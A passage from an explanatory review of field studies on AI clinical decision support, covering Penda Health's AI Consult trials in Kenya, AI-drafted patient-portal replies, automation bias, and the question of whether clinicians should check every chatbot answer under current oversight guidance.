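The largest field studies come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check the notes that a clinical officer enters during a visit. It shows a red alert when something looks wrong or harmful, and the officer decides whether to accept its advice.

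Penda and OpenAI first ran a quality-improvement study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). TIME reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study attributes these results partly to active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then examined what happened to patients in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which now used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

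After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, favoring the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. In absolute terms, the effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Clinical officers with AI did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

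Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's responses to red alerts. They considered 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of the visits. As in the NOHARM trial, clinicians didn't use much of the good advice they received. The experts judged only 42 responses unsafe or inappropriate, too few to measure precisely how often clinicians reject bad advice.

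Hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians edit the drafts before sending them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In pilots with real messages, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. Clinicians often felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. The amount of editing doesn't show what share of errors clinicians catch, because a clinician can rewrite a greeting and overlook a wrong dose.

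One field trial found no sign that physicians copied an AI's assessment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists, and physicians who had its help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This is some reassurance that automation bias is weaker in practice than in experiments with planted errors. However, the physicians may have ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show what they did when it was wrong.

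### Should a clinician check every answer?

The best reason to check every answer is that nobody knows how often current chatbots give dangerous advice in ordinary use. Clinicians can examine the patient, look up records the chatbot hasn't seen and notice errors that no test anticipated. Even reviewers who catch only a small share of errors prevent some harm, as long as they don't make many good answers worse. Reviewing everything at first also gives a hospital the data it needs to decide whether it can safely review less.

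The main objection to having clinicians review every answer is that it takes too many of them. Even at two minutes each, checking 100,000 answers a day would take more than 400 clinicians working eight hours each. Wu and colleagues argue that case-by-case review is neither scalable nor mentally sustainable, and expect clinicians to audit AI systems instead of reading every output. Review can also make answers worse. In the dermatology study, the physicians' final answers were less accurate than the AI's.

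Whether clinicians should check every answer depends on the task. Checking every answer is easy to justify for a new system with an unknown failure rate, or for decisions such as prescribing a drug in pregnancy. For routine questions on which a chatbot has proved more accurate than its reviewers, it is a better use of clinicians' time to read a random sample and any answers that differ from other models' answers. The chatbot's stated confidence is a poor way to choose which answers to review.

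In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues concluded that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where it should take place or how to tell whether it works. They cite the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large AI models and a January 2025 draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medical devices that use AI. According to Ben Shitrit and colleagues, the FDA also recognizes that it is important to evaluate the clinician and the model as a team. Without a required catch rate, a hospital could satisfy a general call for oversight whether its reviewers stopped 90% of unsafe answers or 10%.
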